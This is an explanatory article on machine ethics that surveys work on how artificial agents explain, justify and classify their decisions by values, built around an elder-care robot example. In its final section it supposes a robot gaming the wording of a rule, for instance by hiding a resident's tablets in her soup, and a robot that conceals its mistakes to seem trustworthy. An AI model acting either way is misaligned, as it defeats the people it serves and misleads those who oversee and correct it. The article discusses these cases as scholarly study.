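# Explanation and value-based classification of decisions in artificial ethical agents

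## The four capacities and the terms needed to discuss them

Machine ethics is a field of computer science and moral philosophy that studies how machines could make morally acceptable decisions without a person directing each one. Its literature ranges from essays on what a machine should do to working prototypes. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 such systems. An ethical agent, in the broadest sense, is a system whose choices people can judge right or wrong by moral standards. Writers disagree about what else it needs, but they repeatedly propose four capacities: explaining its moral judgements, responding to the explanations others give, placing a decision in its wider context, and classifying decisions by the values they serve or harm.

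### A care robot and some missed tablets

Elder care is a common source of examples in the field. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn lists decisions a care system would face, such as how insistently to remind someone to take medicine and when to inform relatives. Each involves a conflict between values such as autonomy, privacy, physical health and the family's concerns. In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems presented the public with one such case. Annie, an elderly woman who lives at home with a robot whose main duty is her safety and well-being, refuses her medication. They asked how far the robot may intrude on her privacy and autonomy for the sake of her health.

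Suppose Annie also has a son who telephones every evening. She has left her heart tablets in the dispenser for three days and has asked the robot not to tell him. Tonight he asks the robot how she is. The robot tells him about the missed doses, though it could instead have alerted the visiting nurse, reminded Annie again, or simply recorded them.

If Annie asks why, a robot that can explain its judgement would answer that she had missed three doses, that this medicine is dangerous to stop suddenly, and that the danger outweighed her request. Some of this only requires keeping records. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, built a simulated medication robot that logs which rules each option would break and how each option scores for the resident's wellbeing and autonomy. It also logs the earlier cases that influenced the choice, each with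 an elder-care practitioner's opinion attached. But explaining can itself be morally harmful. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) points out that a robot that disobeys a request and gives its reason may disclose something private about a resident. If the robot had told Annie's son that it would not answer because she did not want her tablets discussed, he would have learned most of what he was asking.

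Annie replies that the tablets make her dizzy, that she fell on Tuesday, and that she has already rung her doctor. To respond to her explanation, the robot has to treat it as a set of reasons, work out whether they bear on its judgement, and then either change the judgement or tell her which of its own reasons still hold. Obeying her without weighing her reasons would not count as responding, and neither would repeating its first answer. Part of responding is the ability to judge other people's conduct as well as one's own. Bonnet and Boissier propose a model of ethical judgement that gives software agents this ability, because the people and machines around them may use different ethical concepts.

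Many facts besides the three missed doses could change the decision. The tablets might be vitamins. Annie might be growing forgetful, or her son might have used her health before to press her into leaving her home. If the robot reports her now, she may hide things from it next month. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot accounts for a little of this context. It lowers its estimate of the resident's wellbeing as the medicine matters more and as the resident misses more doses in a row. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, replying to Colin Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), doubted that rules could cover such matters. In his view, what is appropriate in one situation may be inappropriate in a slightly different one, and he saw no principles governing this.

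Classifying the decision by values means labelling each option with the values it promotes and demotes. Telling the son promotes Annie's health and demotes her privacy and autonomy. Only recording the missed doses does roughly the reverse. Another reminder promotes her health and leaves the choice with her, though Ramanayake and Nallur give each further reminder a worse autonomy score than the last. The labels also make different kinds of decision comparable. For example, a robot that alerts a nurse whenever a resident goes out at night faces a different situation from one that reports missed doses, but its decision involves the same trade-off between values.

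### Explanation, justification and excuse

An *explanation* is an account of why the agent decided as it did. A *justification* is an account of why the decision was right or acceptable, in terms of norms or values. An *excuse* is an acknowledgement that something went wrong, together with grounds for reducing or removing blame.

The robot might answer Annie: "The dispenser recorded three missed doses, and my settings call for a report after three." That explains the disclosure but leaves open whether the settings are good. If it answers, "Stopping this medicine could have killed you, and a threat to life outweighs a confidence," it offers a justification, which she can accept or dispute on moral grounds. If Annie had instead been taking her tablets all along from a spare box, which the dispenser could not register, the robot might offer an excuse by saying, "I should not have told him, but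 the only record I had showed three missed doses."

A true explanation of a decision may not justify it, as when the manufacturer chose the three-dose threshold to protect itself from lawsuits. A sound justification may also have played no part in producing the decision. If a software fault made the robot tell the son on an evening when the danger to Annie warranted it, the danger would justify the disclosure but would not explain it.

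Excuses are awkward when the agent is a machine. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, accept that a system that causes harm in ignorance may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, although its designers might be at fault. They add that this blamelessness does too little to protect the people the system might harm, and conclude that a machine must be aware of possible harms and choose accordingly. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that artificial agents are excused from responsibility in general, because their designers determine the beliefs and desires on which they act. The excuse about the spare box is much narrower, since it concerns a single mistake and would apply equally to a human nurse.

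### Norms, values and value orderings

A *norm* is a rule that requires, permits or forbids an action in certain circumstances. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) found that the people whose views it collected wanted a norm that the robot keep its conversations with residents confidential from third parties. Ramanayake and Nallur gave their simulated robot two norms. It must not disobey the user's instructions, and it must report to a care worker any resident who acknowledges a reminder and then does not take the medicine. If Annie were in that simulation and her request for silence also covered the care worker, the first norm would forbid the report that the second requires.

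A *value* is something that people hold to be worth promoting, such as life, fairness or privacy. An agent either keeps a norm or breaks it, but it can serve a value to a greater or lesser degree. A *value ordering* is a ranking that determines which value prevails when two conflict. The robot tells Annie's son if health ranks above privacy, but not if the order is reversed. *Views on Using Social Robots in Professional Caregiving* describes a test in which Poulsen and Burmeister showed four experts the same care scene several times, changing which value mattered most to the person receiving care. The robot behaved differently each time, which clearly shows the effect of the ordering. Three of the four experts judged its care to be sensitive to the person's values, although the panel was very small.

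Designers can also use adjustable preferences, which are looser than a strict ranking. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot has one for autonomy and one for wellbeing. The stronger its preference for a value, the lower the score an option needs on that value before the robot will consider breaking a rule for the value's sake. The recorded expert opinions must also support the exception.

Public opinion does not give an obvious ordering. In the study behind *Ethics 4.0*, people read about a patient who refuses medication. They found it more morally acceptable, and warmer, for the carer to respect the refusal, and this preference held whether the carer was a human or a robot. Yet they rated the carer who overrode the refusal as more competent and trustworthy.

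### Two scales of ethical agency

The philosopher James Moor proposed the field's best-known classification in 2006 and restated it in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). *Ethical impact agents* are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not; Moor's example is a watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into their design. A cash machine that checks the account before paying out is an implicit ethical agent, and a pill dispenser that locks after each dose would also be one. *Explicit ethical agents* identify and process ethical information, and can resolve conflicts between principles. Moor describes them as acting from ethics and not merely according to it, though he allows that the line between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter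 of degree. *Full ethical agents*, of which normal adult humans are the prime example, make ethical judgements about a wide variety of situations and can often give some justification for them. They also have consciousness, intentionality (roughly, mental states that are about something) and free will.

Justification therefore first appears at the top of Moor's scale, and many readers treat it as the mark of the highest level. The roboticist Alan Winfield did so in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015). His robot simulated the consequences of each possible next action and chose between them using rules for minimising harm. He classed it as an explicit ethical agent but not a full one, partly because it could not justify its decisions afterwards.

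Moor's own texts link justification to full agency less neatly. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), he distinguishes full from explicit agents by their consciousness, intentionality and free will, and mentions justification only in passing. He also recommends testing explicit ethical robots by asking them to justify their decisions, because people disagree too much about ethics for a comparison of verdicts to be enough. On that proposal, even a robot well short of full agency would have to justify its decisions.

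Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* classifies systems by how autonomous they are and how sensitive they are to moral considerations, instead of sorting them into ranked kinds. A hammer has neither property. In Misselhorn's account, a child safety lock has some ethical sensitivity but no autonomy, an autopilot has much autonomy but little sensitivity, and MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, has much sensitivity but little autonomy.

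Systems move along these dimensions from operational to functional morality. Under *operational morality*, as Wallach explained in a talk for the Carnegie Council, the designers know more or less what situations the system will meet and program its responses in advance. *Functional morality* begins where designers can no longer predict those situations, so the machine has to assess moral challenges itself. Full moral agency is a further stage beyond functional morality. This scheme does not match Moor's exactly, since an autopilot is an implicit ethical agent on Moor's scale, but Wallach and Allen credit it with functional morality.

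Neither of Wallach and Allen's dimensions measures the ability to justify. A robot could assess Annie's situation with great sensitivity, act on the result, and be unable to tell her why. Misselhorn, who wants a stricter account of when a machine is a moral agent, introduces reasons. On the standard theory she uses, a reason combines a belief with a pro-attitude, meaning an attitude that something ought to come about. The robot's reason for telling the son would combine the pro-attitude that Annie's health ought to be protected with the belief that telling him will protect it. Being able to state and defend such a reason is a further ability.

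### Three families of ethical theory

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute defines *consequentialist* theories as those holding that an act is right if and only if, and because, its consequences, judged impartially, are the best of any option open to the agent. A consequentialist robot would estimate how each option affects the wellbeing of everyone involved, including Annie's son, and choose the option with the best total. Its designers first have to decide how to measure wellbeing and how far ahead to look.

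*Deontological* theories judge an act by whether it follows moral rules or duties. A deontological robot would check its options against a duty of confidentiality and a duty to protect life. It needs further instruction for cases where these duties conflict.

In *virtue ethics*, the right act is one that a person with good moral dispositions, such as benevolence and courage, would perform. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that designers have seldom used it, partly because rules are easier to program than character traits.

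Real systems often mix the three. Ramanayake and Nallur describe their robot as inspired by virtue ethics, but it also checks rules and calculates utilities. The choice of theory affects how a system justifies its decisions. The robot could justify the same answer to the son by its likely outcome, by a duty to protect life, or as what a caring person would have said.

### The main views and where they divide

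Some writers hold that a system that cannot justify its decisions falls short of being an ethical agent. The AI researcher Pat Langley has built this idea into definitions of different kinds of agency. Others want decisions to be classified and explained by values. Value-based argumentation, a formal method, does this by attaching to each argument the value it promotes.

A third view is that an ethical agent needs only *moral performance*, which is giving morally appropriate answers, and can do without *moral competence*, which is giving those answers because of the morally relevant considerations. Dancy's reply to Allen leans this way, holding that a machine that selects the appropriate option case by case need not have the concept of appropriateness. Finally, some critics agree that an ethical agent must give moral reasons but deny that machines can give them. Graff (2024) is more mildly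 sceptical, holding in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* that machines are unlikely to reach full moral competence but may still be workable in restricted areas of public morality.

Four questions divide these camps:

1. Must an explanation be *faithful*, that is, must it report the considerations that really produced the decision? If a fixed three-dose threshold led the robot to tell Annie's son and it cited her heart condition only afterwards, its defenders and critics will disagree about whether she has had an explanation at all.
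2. Should an agent change its judgement when others explain theirs? Annie's dizziness looks like a good reason to reconsider, but a robot that gives way to every objection is easy to talk out of a correct decision.
3. How much of the wider context must a moral decision take in? The son's past conduct may matter a great deal, and finding out about it takes time and intrudes on the family.
4. Which values should the classification use, and who ranks them? Annie, her son, the nurse and the manufacturer could each produce a different list.

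## The view that an ethical agent must be able to justify its decisions

People who say that an ethical agent must be able to justify its decisions may be making a *constitutive* claim or a *practical* one. The constitutive claim is that giving reasons for one's conduct is part of being an ethical agent, so a machine that could never give reasons would not be an ethical agent, however well it behaved. The practical claim is that people need a machine's reasons in order to judge how far to trust it, correct it, and decide who is responsible for what it does.

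The practical and constitutive claims need different support. An experiment on trust can count for or against the practical claim but does not bear on the constitutive one. A separate tool that explained the machine from outside might fully meet the practical need, but it would not meet the constitutive requirement, which concerns what the agent itself can do.

### Reasons as part of agency

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, makes the strongest version of the constitutive claim. He argues that behaviour is action only if it can be explained both by causes, such as biology or circuitry, and by reasons the agent gives. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only causal explanations. A person who holds her breath to stop the hiccups is acting, because she could have reasoned that it might work and was worth trying. Her reasons need not be good, but they must be coherent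 enough to explain what she did, and it must be reasonable to attribute them to her.

Hooker applies this to a household robot that has not washed the dishes. When asked why, it answers that its joints are beginning to rust and that water would make them worse. When asked how it knows, it says that a mechanic found the rust at a check-up and advised it to keep dry until someone applied a protective coating. Hooker holds that if its owner can routinely have such conversations with it, she can rationally regard it as an agent, even if she knows the program well enough to predict everything it does. The robot does not need feelings, and it does not need to explain every movement of its arms, since people also do many things from habit.

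He then extends this account of agency to ethics by arguing that reasons that justify an action for one agent must justify it for anyone to whom they apply. Someone who lies because it is convenient therefore adopts lying for convenience as a policy for everyone, and under that policy nobody would believe the lies. The liar's reasons are self-defeating and cannot explain the behaviour, so the behaviour is not action. On this view, a truly autonomous machine must be ethical.

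This view is hard to accept because it implies that a burglar who plans for weeks is not acting, and that there are no wrong actions to condemn or excuse. Hooker accepts much of this and proposes dropping the notion of responsibility altogether. A reader can reject that proposal and still agree that agency requires reasons. Hooker allows agents, human or mechanical, to be hard to read, as long as others can learn to discern their motives. This is a weaker requirement than being able to state a justification when asked, which Moor associates with full ethical agents.

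### Langley's three kinds of agency

Pat Langley turned the demand into a research programme, starting with a practical argument. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) argued that people will not trust autonomous agents that cannot explain their decisions. Their example is a military robot that carries out a mission and then answers a supervisor's questions at a debriefing. It should be able to say which alternatives it considered, what it did, where events departed from its plan and how it adapted. They suggested judging such agents partly by whether people can predict an agent's behaviour after talking to it.

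Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, added norms, by which he means laws, military orders and informal customs as well as moral tenets. He defines three abilities:

- A system exhibits *explainable agency* if it can give the reasons for its activities on request.
- It exhibits *normative agency* if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible.
- It exhibits *justified agency* if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them.

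His main example is a person driving a friend with a ruptured appendix to the hospital. The driver speeds, weaves between lanes, runs red lights and drives on the sidewalk, though he takes care not to hit anyone or lose control. Afterwards he explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, so getting to the hospital quickly mattered more than courtesy or traffic law. Nearly everything in this explanation is a norm, either one he broke or the one he put above the rest. If he had said only that he wanted to reach the hospital, he would not have explained to a police officer why he was entitled to run the lights.

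Langley's definition is easier to satisfy than the word "justified" suggests. An agent in a society with unjust norms could exhibit justified agency by following those norms and citing them. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) distinguishes explanation from justification more strictly. It defines a normative explanation as a true answer to why something has its normative features, and treats justification as a matter of what makes a response fitting. It also requires that moral words, when people apply them to AI agents, ultimately refer to moral categories. By that standard, citing a custom explains an action in normative terms but may not establish whether the action is morally justified.

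Langley says an agent must carry out four functions to support explanation. While choosing its route, a self-driving car in the hospital driver's place would *generate* a record of the options, such as stopping at every light or running them, and of why it prefers one. It would *store* the record in an episodic memory, which holds what the system has considered and done, and index it for later use. When the officer asks about the sidewalk, the car would turn the question into a search cue and *retrieve* the decisions that concern that stretch of road. It would then *communicate* the relevant part in words the officer understands, with no more detail than the question needs. Langley wants explanations to give the reasons that actually guided the choice, and concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets are inadequate.

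### Why the hypothesis is empirical

Langley hypothesizes that any system with explainable agency and normative agency will also exhibit justified agency, without any additional mechanism. The reasoning is that norms are much like goals. If a designer encodes a self-driving car's norm "do not drive on the sidewalk" in the same way as its goal "reach the hospital", the mechanism that explains the car's choices in terms of its goals should also explain them in terms of its norms.

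Langley denies that this hypothesis is true by definition. Justified agency, as he defines it, requires both of the other two abilities, but a system could have both and fail to connect them. For example, a delivery robot could explain its routes by distance and battery use, but obey traffic law through a separate filter that leaves no record in its memory. If asked about a detour, it could not mention the one-way street that caused it. Langley names other ways the hypothesis might fail: norms may require richer explanations than goals do, planning with norms may require reasoning that planning with goals and utilities does not, and normative questions may need new forms of answer.

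One of the open problems he lists seems especially difficult for the hypothesis. Some circumstances make breaking a norm more acceptable without making the breach any less serious. Ordinary goals have no obvious counterpart, because missing one is simply a loss.

Langley proposes to test the hypothesis with *lesion studies*, in which researchers compare a system's behaviour with and without some of its components. They would extend an existing agent architecture separately with a facility for explaining past activities and with norms that guide behaviour. After showing that each extension works on suitable scenarios, they would merge the two. With only the explanation facility, the agent should explain its choices in terms of its goals. With only the norms, it should behave properly but be unable to explain why. With both, and nothing else, it should give acceptable explanations in terms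 of norms. If it needed a further component to answer normative questions, the hypothesis would be false. Langley suggests simulated city driving as a testbed, and expects most of the work to go into devising scenarios that require normative reasoning and questions that elicit it. He does not settle who decides whether an explanation is acceptable, which could easily affect the result.

### Explaining with the reasons that decide

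If an explanation must give the real reasons for a decision, a natural design is to have the machine decide using reasons it can later cite. Hooker and Kim do this in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* with *action plans*, which are rules of the form C ⇒ A, meaning "if reasons C apply, do A." A shopper's plan might be "if I would like a new watch and can get away with stealing one, I will steal it." The reasons must be jointly sufficient for the action and individually necessary. The plan must also be *maximal*, meaning as general as the agent's actual reasoning.

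Maximality matters because it blocks reasons that someone has cut to fit the occasion. Hooker and Kim describe an ambulance driver who uses the siren, with no emergency, because he is late for a meeting with his boss. So narrow a plan might pass an ethical test, since the situation is rare. But if he would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his real plan covers any occasion when punctuality is really important and he can get away with it. That plan fails their *generalization principle*, which an action plan of agent *a* satisfies only if

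◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) ).

P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ means that the agent can rationally believe it. The formula therefore requires that the driver can rationally believe he could still have these reasons and act on them if everyone with the same reasons did the same. He cannot believe this, because the city would start monitoring its drivers. Two further tests require that a plan not interfere with other agents' ethical action plans, and that it produce at least as much expected utility as any available alternative that passes the other tests.

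A machine with rules of this kind explains an action by citing the maximal plan behind the rule that prompted it. Hooker and Kim discuss a case similar to Annie's, in which a patient refuses medicine and the system must decide whether to notify a supervisor. They criticise the work of Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who relied on ethicists' intuitions and treated notification as a violation of autonomy. Hooker and Kim argue that the patient's wish not to have the supervisor notified is a preference and not an action plan, so notification does not interfere with anything the patient is doing. Notification conflicts with autonomy only if it causes the patient to lose some privilege, and informed consent given in advance removes that conflict. Their rule is to notify the supervisor if the patient has consented to notification and has not taken the medicine on time.

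With such a rule, a robot could tell a patient, "You agreed that I would report missed doses, and you missed one." Annie did not agree to this, but if her son's knowing restricts nothing she plans to do, telling him passes the autonomy test. Her privacy is then missing from the explanation, because a reasons-based explanation can include only the considerations covered by the principles that generate the reasons.

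Hooker and Kim's design is also limited because, in this paper, they treat the programmer rather than the machine as the agent in the full sense. The programmer identifies the maximal plans and applies the tests, so the machine can cite its plan but has not done the reasoning that makes the plan acceptable. Their design therefore supports the practical claim, but it supports the constitutive claim less than Hooker's own paper does.

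### One argument graph for deciding and explaining

In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) have the machine itself weigh reasons. Their example is a hospital robot that serves three patients and has a limited battery. A request may be for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. Patients cannot state a priority, because they might always state the highest, so the robot has no information about the specific task until it arrives. It must choose between answering the request and recharging with only the probability of each task available.

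They first consider letting the robot simply maximise expected utility. A robot standing beside a patient who needs resuscitation might then work out that recharging now would let it save more people later, and turn away. Some ethicists would call that wrong, and Baum and colleagues add that people who saw it happen would not trust the robot. So they introduce ranked moral principles, each of which determines the permissible options in a given state of the world. Since the robot does not know the state of the world for certain, it applies the principles by building a graph of arguments:

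1. *Case distinction.* For every state of the world compatible with its knowledge, and every principle that applies there, the robot constructs an argument that certain options are permissible.
2. *Reason aggregation.* Each argument supplies a reason for the options it permits. The strength of the reason is the probability of the case multiplied by the relevance of the principle. The robot adds up the strengths for each option.
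3. *Final action determination.* The robot adds each option's expected utility for its ordinary task and picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose the robot's battery is low, and there is a 10% chance that the patient needs resuscitation and a 90% chance that he wants water. The principle of saving life has a relevance of 100, and the principle of keeping enough charge has a relevance of 5. The reason for answering then has a strength of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the reason for recharging has a strength of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the expected utilities are equal, the robot goes to the patient. The graph it keeps already contains what it needs to explain the decision, namely that there was a one in ten chance that he was dying and that life matters far more than the battery. Baum and colleagues call explanation a by-product of deciding this way. They also point out that a person with the same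 information could reach the same result independently.

If the chance of an emergency falls to 1%, the strengths become 1 and 4.95, and the robot recharges. If the patient was in fact dying, the robot has left him to die but can still justify its decision. Baum and colleagues accept this consequence. They say that a robot of this kind may not be verifiably ethical, but its behaviour is always justifiable. For dangerous systems such as autonomous weapons, they would instead let the principles override every other consideration.

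"Justifiable" here means supported by the strongest reasons, given the robot's own weights. If the patient's family asked why life counts for twenty times as much as the battery and not a thousand times, they could not find the answer in the graph, because the relevance figures are among its inputs. Baum and colleagues also leave open how to turn the graph into a useful explanation and how to keep the number of cases small enough to compute.

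### Speith's case for explainability

Speith later built a longer argument around the practical claim in his doctoral thesis, *Building Bridges for Better Machines* (Speith, 2023), and summarised it in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability* (Speith, 2024). He asks the reader to imagine a care robot that sees a patient close to death and turns away. Onlookers who know that the robot has moral capacities will begin to doubt them. If it explains that it called a doctor because its battery would not have lasted, they can see that it worked as intended. Without that explanation, they cannot tell whether it acted well or malfunctioned.

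Speith likewise argues that explanations help with correction and accountability. When a machine does something unacceptable, an explanation can show where its moral capacities are defective, and whether a developer made a programming error or the ethicist designed those capacities badly. An operator who acts on recommendations without understanding them merely carries them out and cannot fairly be held responsible. If she can see the reasons, she can compare them with her own view and accept or reject the advice.

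Speith concedes that explanations do not always make people more accepting of a system. Someone who learns that a system relies on principles she condemns will accept it less. He does not count this as a failure, because the aim is acceptance that the system deserves.

Speith also holds that explainability can be not only useful but part of machine ethics itself, since giving an explanation can be an ethical requirement. This duty-based claim falls between the constitutive and practical claims, and is related to T. M. Scanlon's idea that moral conduct is conduct one can justify to others. A robot that owed Annie an explanation and could not give one would be failing in a duty, as people sometimes do, but that alone would not stop it from being an ethical agent.

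The practical case is persuasive, particularly on correction, but it does not establish that the agent itself must do the explaining. Speith's thesis explicitly allows for methods that explain a machine from the outside, and he aims to make machines behave better, not to build full moral agents. Someone who holds the constitutive claim will have to argue for it on other grounds.

### A robot that answers for its shopping

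In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) describe a system they built and present as an implementation of Langley's definition of justified agency. In their example, a user who wants a pair of glasses and a watch sends a robot to a shop that sells both. The robot has enough money for only one, but it could walk out without paying.

The robot has two rules, written in a form of temporal logic, which is a logic for statements about what holds over a course of events:

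⟨o⟩. G ¬( leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o) )

⟨o⟩. F ( leave ∧ holding(o) )

G means "always" and F means "eventually". The G rule forbids the robot from ever leaving the shop holding an object it has not bought. The F rule requires it to eventually leave holding every object. The prefix ⟨o⟩ makes the robot count one violation for each object that breaks the rule. Every rule also has a priority and a weight. The robot may trade off rules of equal priority by weight, but following lower-priority rules can never make up for breaking a higher-priority one. The rule against theft has the higher priority, so the robot picks up the glasses, buys them and leaves. Its only violation is leaving without the watch.

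The user can ask what rules the robot follows, what it did, and which rules it broke. To answer a "why" question, the system first checks whether the question's premise is true. If the user asks why the robot bought nothing, it replies that it bought the glasses. The system then checks whether the robot could have done otherwise. If the user asks why it did not buy everything, the robot replies that this was impossible. If the premise is true and an alternative was possible, the system constructs an alternative course of events and compares its rule violations with those of the actual one.

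When a user asks why the robot did not leave with everything, the system finds a course of action in which the robot picks up both objects, buys the watch and walks out with the unpaid glasses. The robot answers that it could have done this, but that it would have broken more important rules. If the user presses, it describes this alternative, including the theft, and says that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. Asked why it bought the glasses, the robot doesn't invent a reason and says that not buying them would have broken no more important rule. It could just as well have bought the watch.

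Kasenberg and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and got usable data from 89. Each participant read five transcripts of conversations with the robot and rated three statements on a five-point scale. The study compared the full system with two weaker versions. In one, the robot gave vague answers written by the researchers, saying only that the alternative would have broken more important rules. In the other, it gave the full content but inserted the rules almost literally, producing phrases such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".

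| Participant's rating | Difference among the three versions | Full system against vague answers | Full system against literal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands what the robot is trying to communicate | F(2,86) = 14.26, p < .001, η² = .25 | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| Understands how the robot makes decisions | F(2,86) = 16.82, p < .001, η² = .28 | p = .001 | p < .001 |
| Trusts the robot to obey norms in a principled way | F(2,86) = 5.70, p = .005, η² = .12 | p = .060 | p = .004 |

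The full system scored higher in every statistically significant comparison. The two weaker versions did not differ significantly from each other. (η² is the share of variation in ratings associated with the version people read.)

The researchers concluded that the study confirmed their hypotheses, including that the full system would earn more trust than both alternatives. This overstates the evidence on trust, because the system's advantage over vague answers fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its advantage over literal rules may partly reflect people's distrust of garbled English. The evidence on understanding is better, although it comes from participants' own reports after reading transcripts. The researchers did not test whether participants could predict what the robot would do next, a more objective measure that Langley and colleagues had suggested.

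### How far this supports Langley's hypothesis

The shopping robot gives some support to Langley's view that norms are a variety of goal. The robot's F rule is the user's goal and its G rule is a moral norm, but Kasenberg and colleagues write both in the same notation and use a single comparison procedure to explain choices that involve either. They needed no special component for norms.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested only one system, whereas the hypothesis covers any system with the two abilities. They also designed theirs to give normative explanations from the outset, while Langley's test requires merging two extensions that researchers have shown to work separately. Their experiment varied the content and wording of the answers but never removed the norms or the ability to explain. The closest it came to a lesion study was the version with literal rules, which kept the content and made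 only the communication worse. Ratings fell sharply, so communication, the last of Langley's four functions, evidently matters a lot. We can learn little about the other three from this experiment. The system also does not follow his scheme closely, since it works out an alternative when someone asks instead of looking up the options it weighed at the time.

The case of the hospital driver would also be difficult for Kasenberg and colleagues' system. With saving life ranked above traffic law, the system could reply that stopping at the lights would have broken a more important rule. But the driver ran the lights because he *thought* his friend might die, and Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the outcome of every action is certain. They acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive and that explaining bad results due to chance needs further research. They also assume that the robot has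 acted optimally by its rules, so it can defend its decision but never considers that the alternative might have been better, and has no way to find out that it was wrong.

The robot can defend its decision by saying that theft is worse than coming home without the watch, but it cannot say why. This defence meets Langley's definition but falls short of justification in the fuller sense. The study also did not ask participants whether they thought the decision was right.

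The same framework shows how explanation can help with correction. In a companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), the user can add or remove a norm in ordinary English, or ask the robot to suppose a change and say what it would have done. When a user tells the robot that it must not leave the shop, it adds the norm and then lists its departure among its violations. The arrangement is crude, since each new norm outranks the old ones and nothing stops a malicious user from deleting the rule against theft. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest accepting deletions only from trusted users, or making some moral norms permanent.

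### Systems of 2025 and 2026

In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) present a program that schedules hospital nurses under twenty policies and explains its choices. When a user questions an assignment, the program examines what would have happened without it and looks for penalties that the actual schedule avoids. The method closely resembles the shopping robot's, but some policies allow exceptions, and numerical penalties for violations replace strict priorities. The penalty for breaking a nurse's preference is 3 points. The penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, so assigning one nurse to a shift that needs three adds 7 points.

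Merhout and Inclezan chose these figures so that staffing would count for more than preferences. But if the penalties are added together, breaking three preferences adds 9 points and leaving a shift one nurse short adds 6, so the program would leave the shift short rather than break the three preferences. A hospital manager might well reject that decision even if the program explained it accurately. An explanation in terms of penalties would at least show her which number to change.

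Researchers have also tried to give explicit reasons to agents that learn by reward and punishment, the kind of system Langley doubted. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes a module that stores moral reasons and their order of priority, derives obligations from them, and blocks any action that conflicts with those obligations. The module revises its reasons using a moral judge's feedback on particular cases. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains why this helps with correction. An agent might wrongly rank its reason not to push people off a bridge above its reason to rescue a drowning person. Someone who can see the ranking can correct that mistake, whereas from a penalty alone the agent could learn only that something had gone wrong. The paper also argues that an action is morally justifiable if normative reasons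 sufficiently support it. Such a module can explain why it blocked an action, but not why the learned part of the agent chose one permitted action over another.

Language models have made the communicating function much easier to build. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, organised a robot around the four functions of explainable agency. The robot and a human worker inspect the cases of solid-state drives. The robot records the cost, duration and number of tasks of each joint plan in a structured memory and retrieves comparisons between plans, which a language model puts into plain words. The explanations were shorter and clearer than those of an earlier method without a language model, and they preserved the meaning. The robot can say that one plan had a higher cost than another, or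 that it was unusual, but it has no norms to cite. It therefore resembles the explanation-only system in Langley's proposed experiment, and adding norms without changing how it generates explanations would fairly test his hypothesis.

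## The view that decisions should be classified and explained by values

The shopping robot that Kasenberg and colleagues built could report that its rule against theft outranked its errand, but not what either rule was for. Supporters of value-based classification think an agent should know which values each option promotes or demotes, choose by ranking those values, and explain its choice in the same terms. Such a robot would leave the watch behind because it ranks other people's property above its user's convenience. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon and his colleagues have developed this view in the most detail.

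### Why rules are not enough

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that nobody can write a set of rules that a clever machine could follow only in the intended way. Any rule allows unlimited interpretations, some of which fit its wording but defeat its purpose. They call this the *Interpretation Problem* and trace it to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. A designer can add rules to exclude bad interpretations, but each new rule also needs interpreting. Suppose the robot that looks after Annie has the rule "make sure she takes her tablets." It could comply by crushing them into her soup. If its designers then forbid hiding medicine in food, it could dissolve the tablets in her tea.

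Badea and Artus argue that people cope with this by interpreting rules in light of unstated values. One of their examples is the "flying wedge" in American football, in which the team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the pitch together. No rule forbade this and it worked very well, but the sport banned it because it was dangerous, dull to watch, and made strength matter more than skill. The rules had never mentioned skill or flair, and people may not have realised how much they valued them until the wedge threatened them. Tax law develops in a similar way, as accountants find lawful schemes that defeat its purpose and legislators respond with new rules, which allow new schemes.

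The same argument applies to values. Once a programmer enters "health" as a value, the robot has to interpret that word too, and secretly dosing Annie's soup arguably promotes her health. Badea and Artus accept that any program has to start from symbols of some kind, and they hope only to reduce the problem. They argue that the vagueness of values can be useful because it lets an agent improvise while keeping to a certain character, and that designers can correct the agent's understanding by watching how it behaves. They also recommend *relational values*, such as being trusted, which people can measure by asking those who deal with the agent. But a robot that aims to be trusted might conceal its mistakes, so relational values can be misread too.

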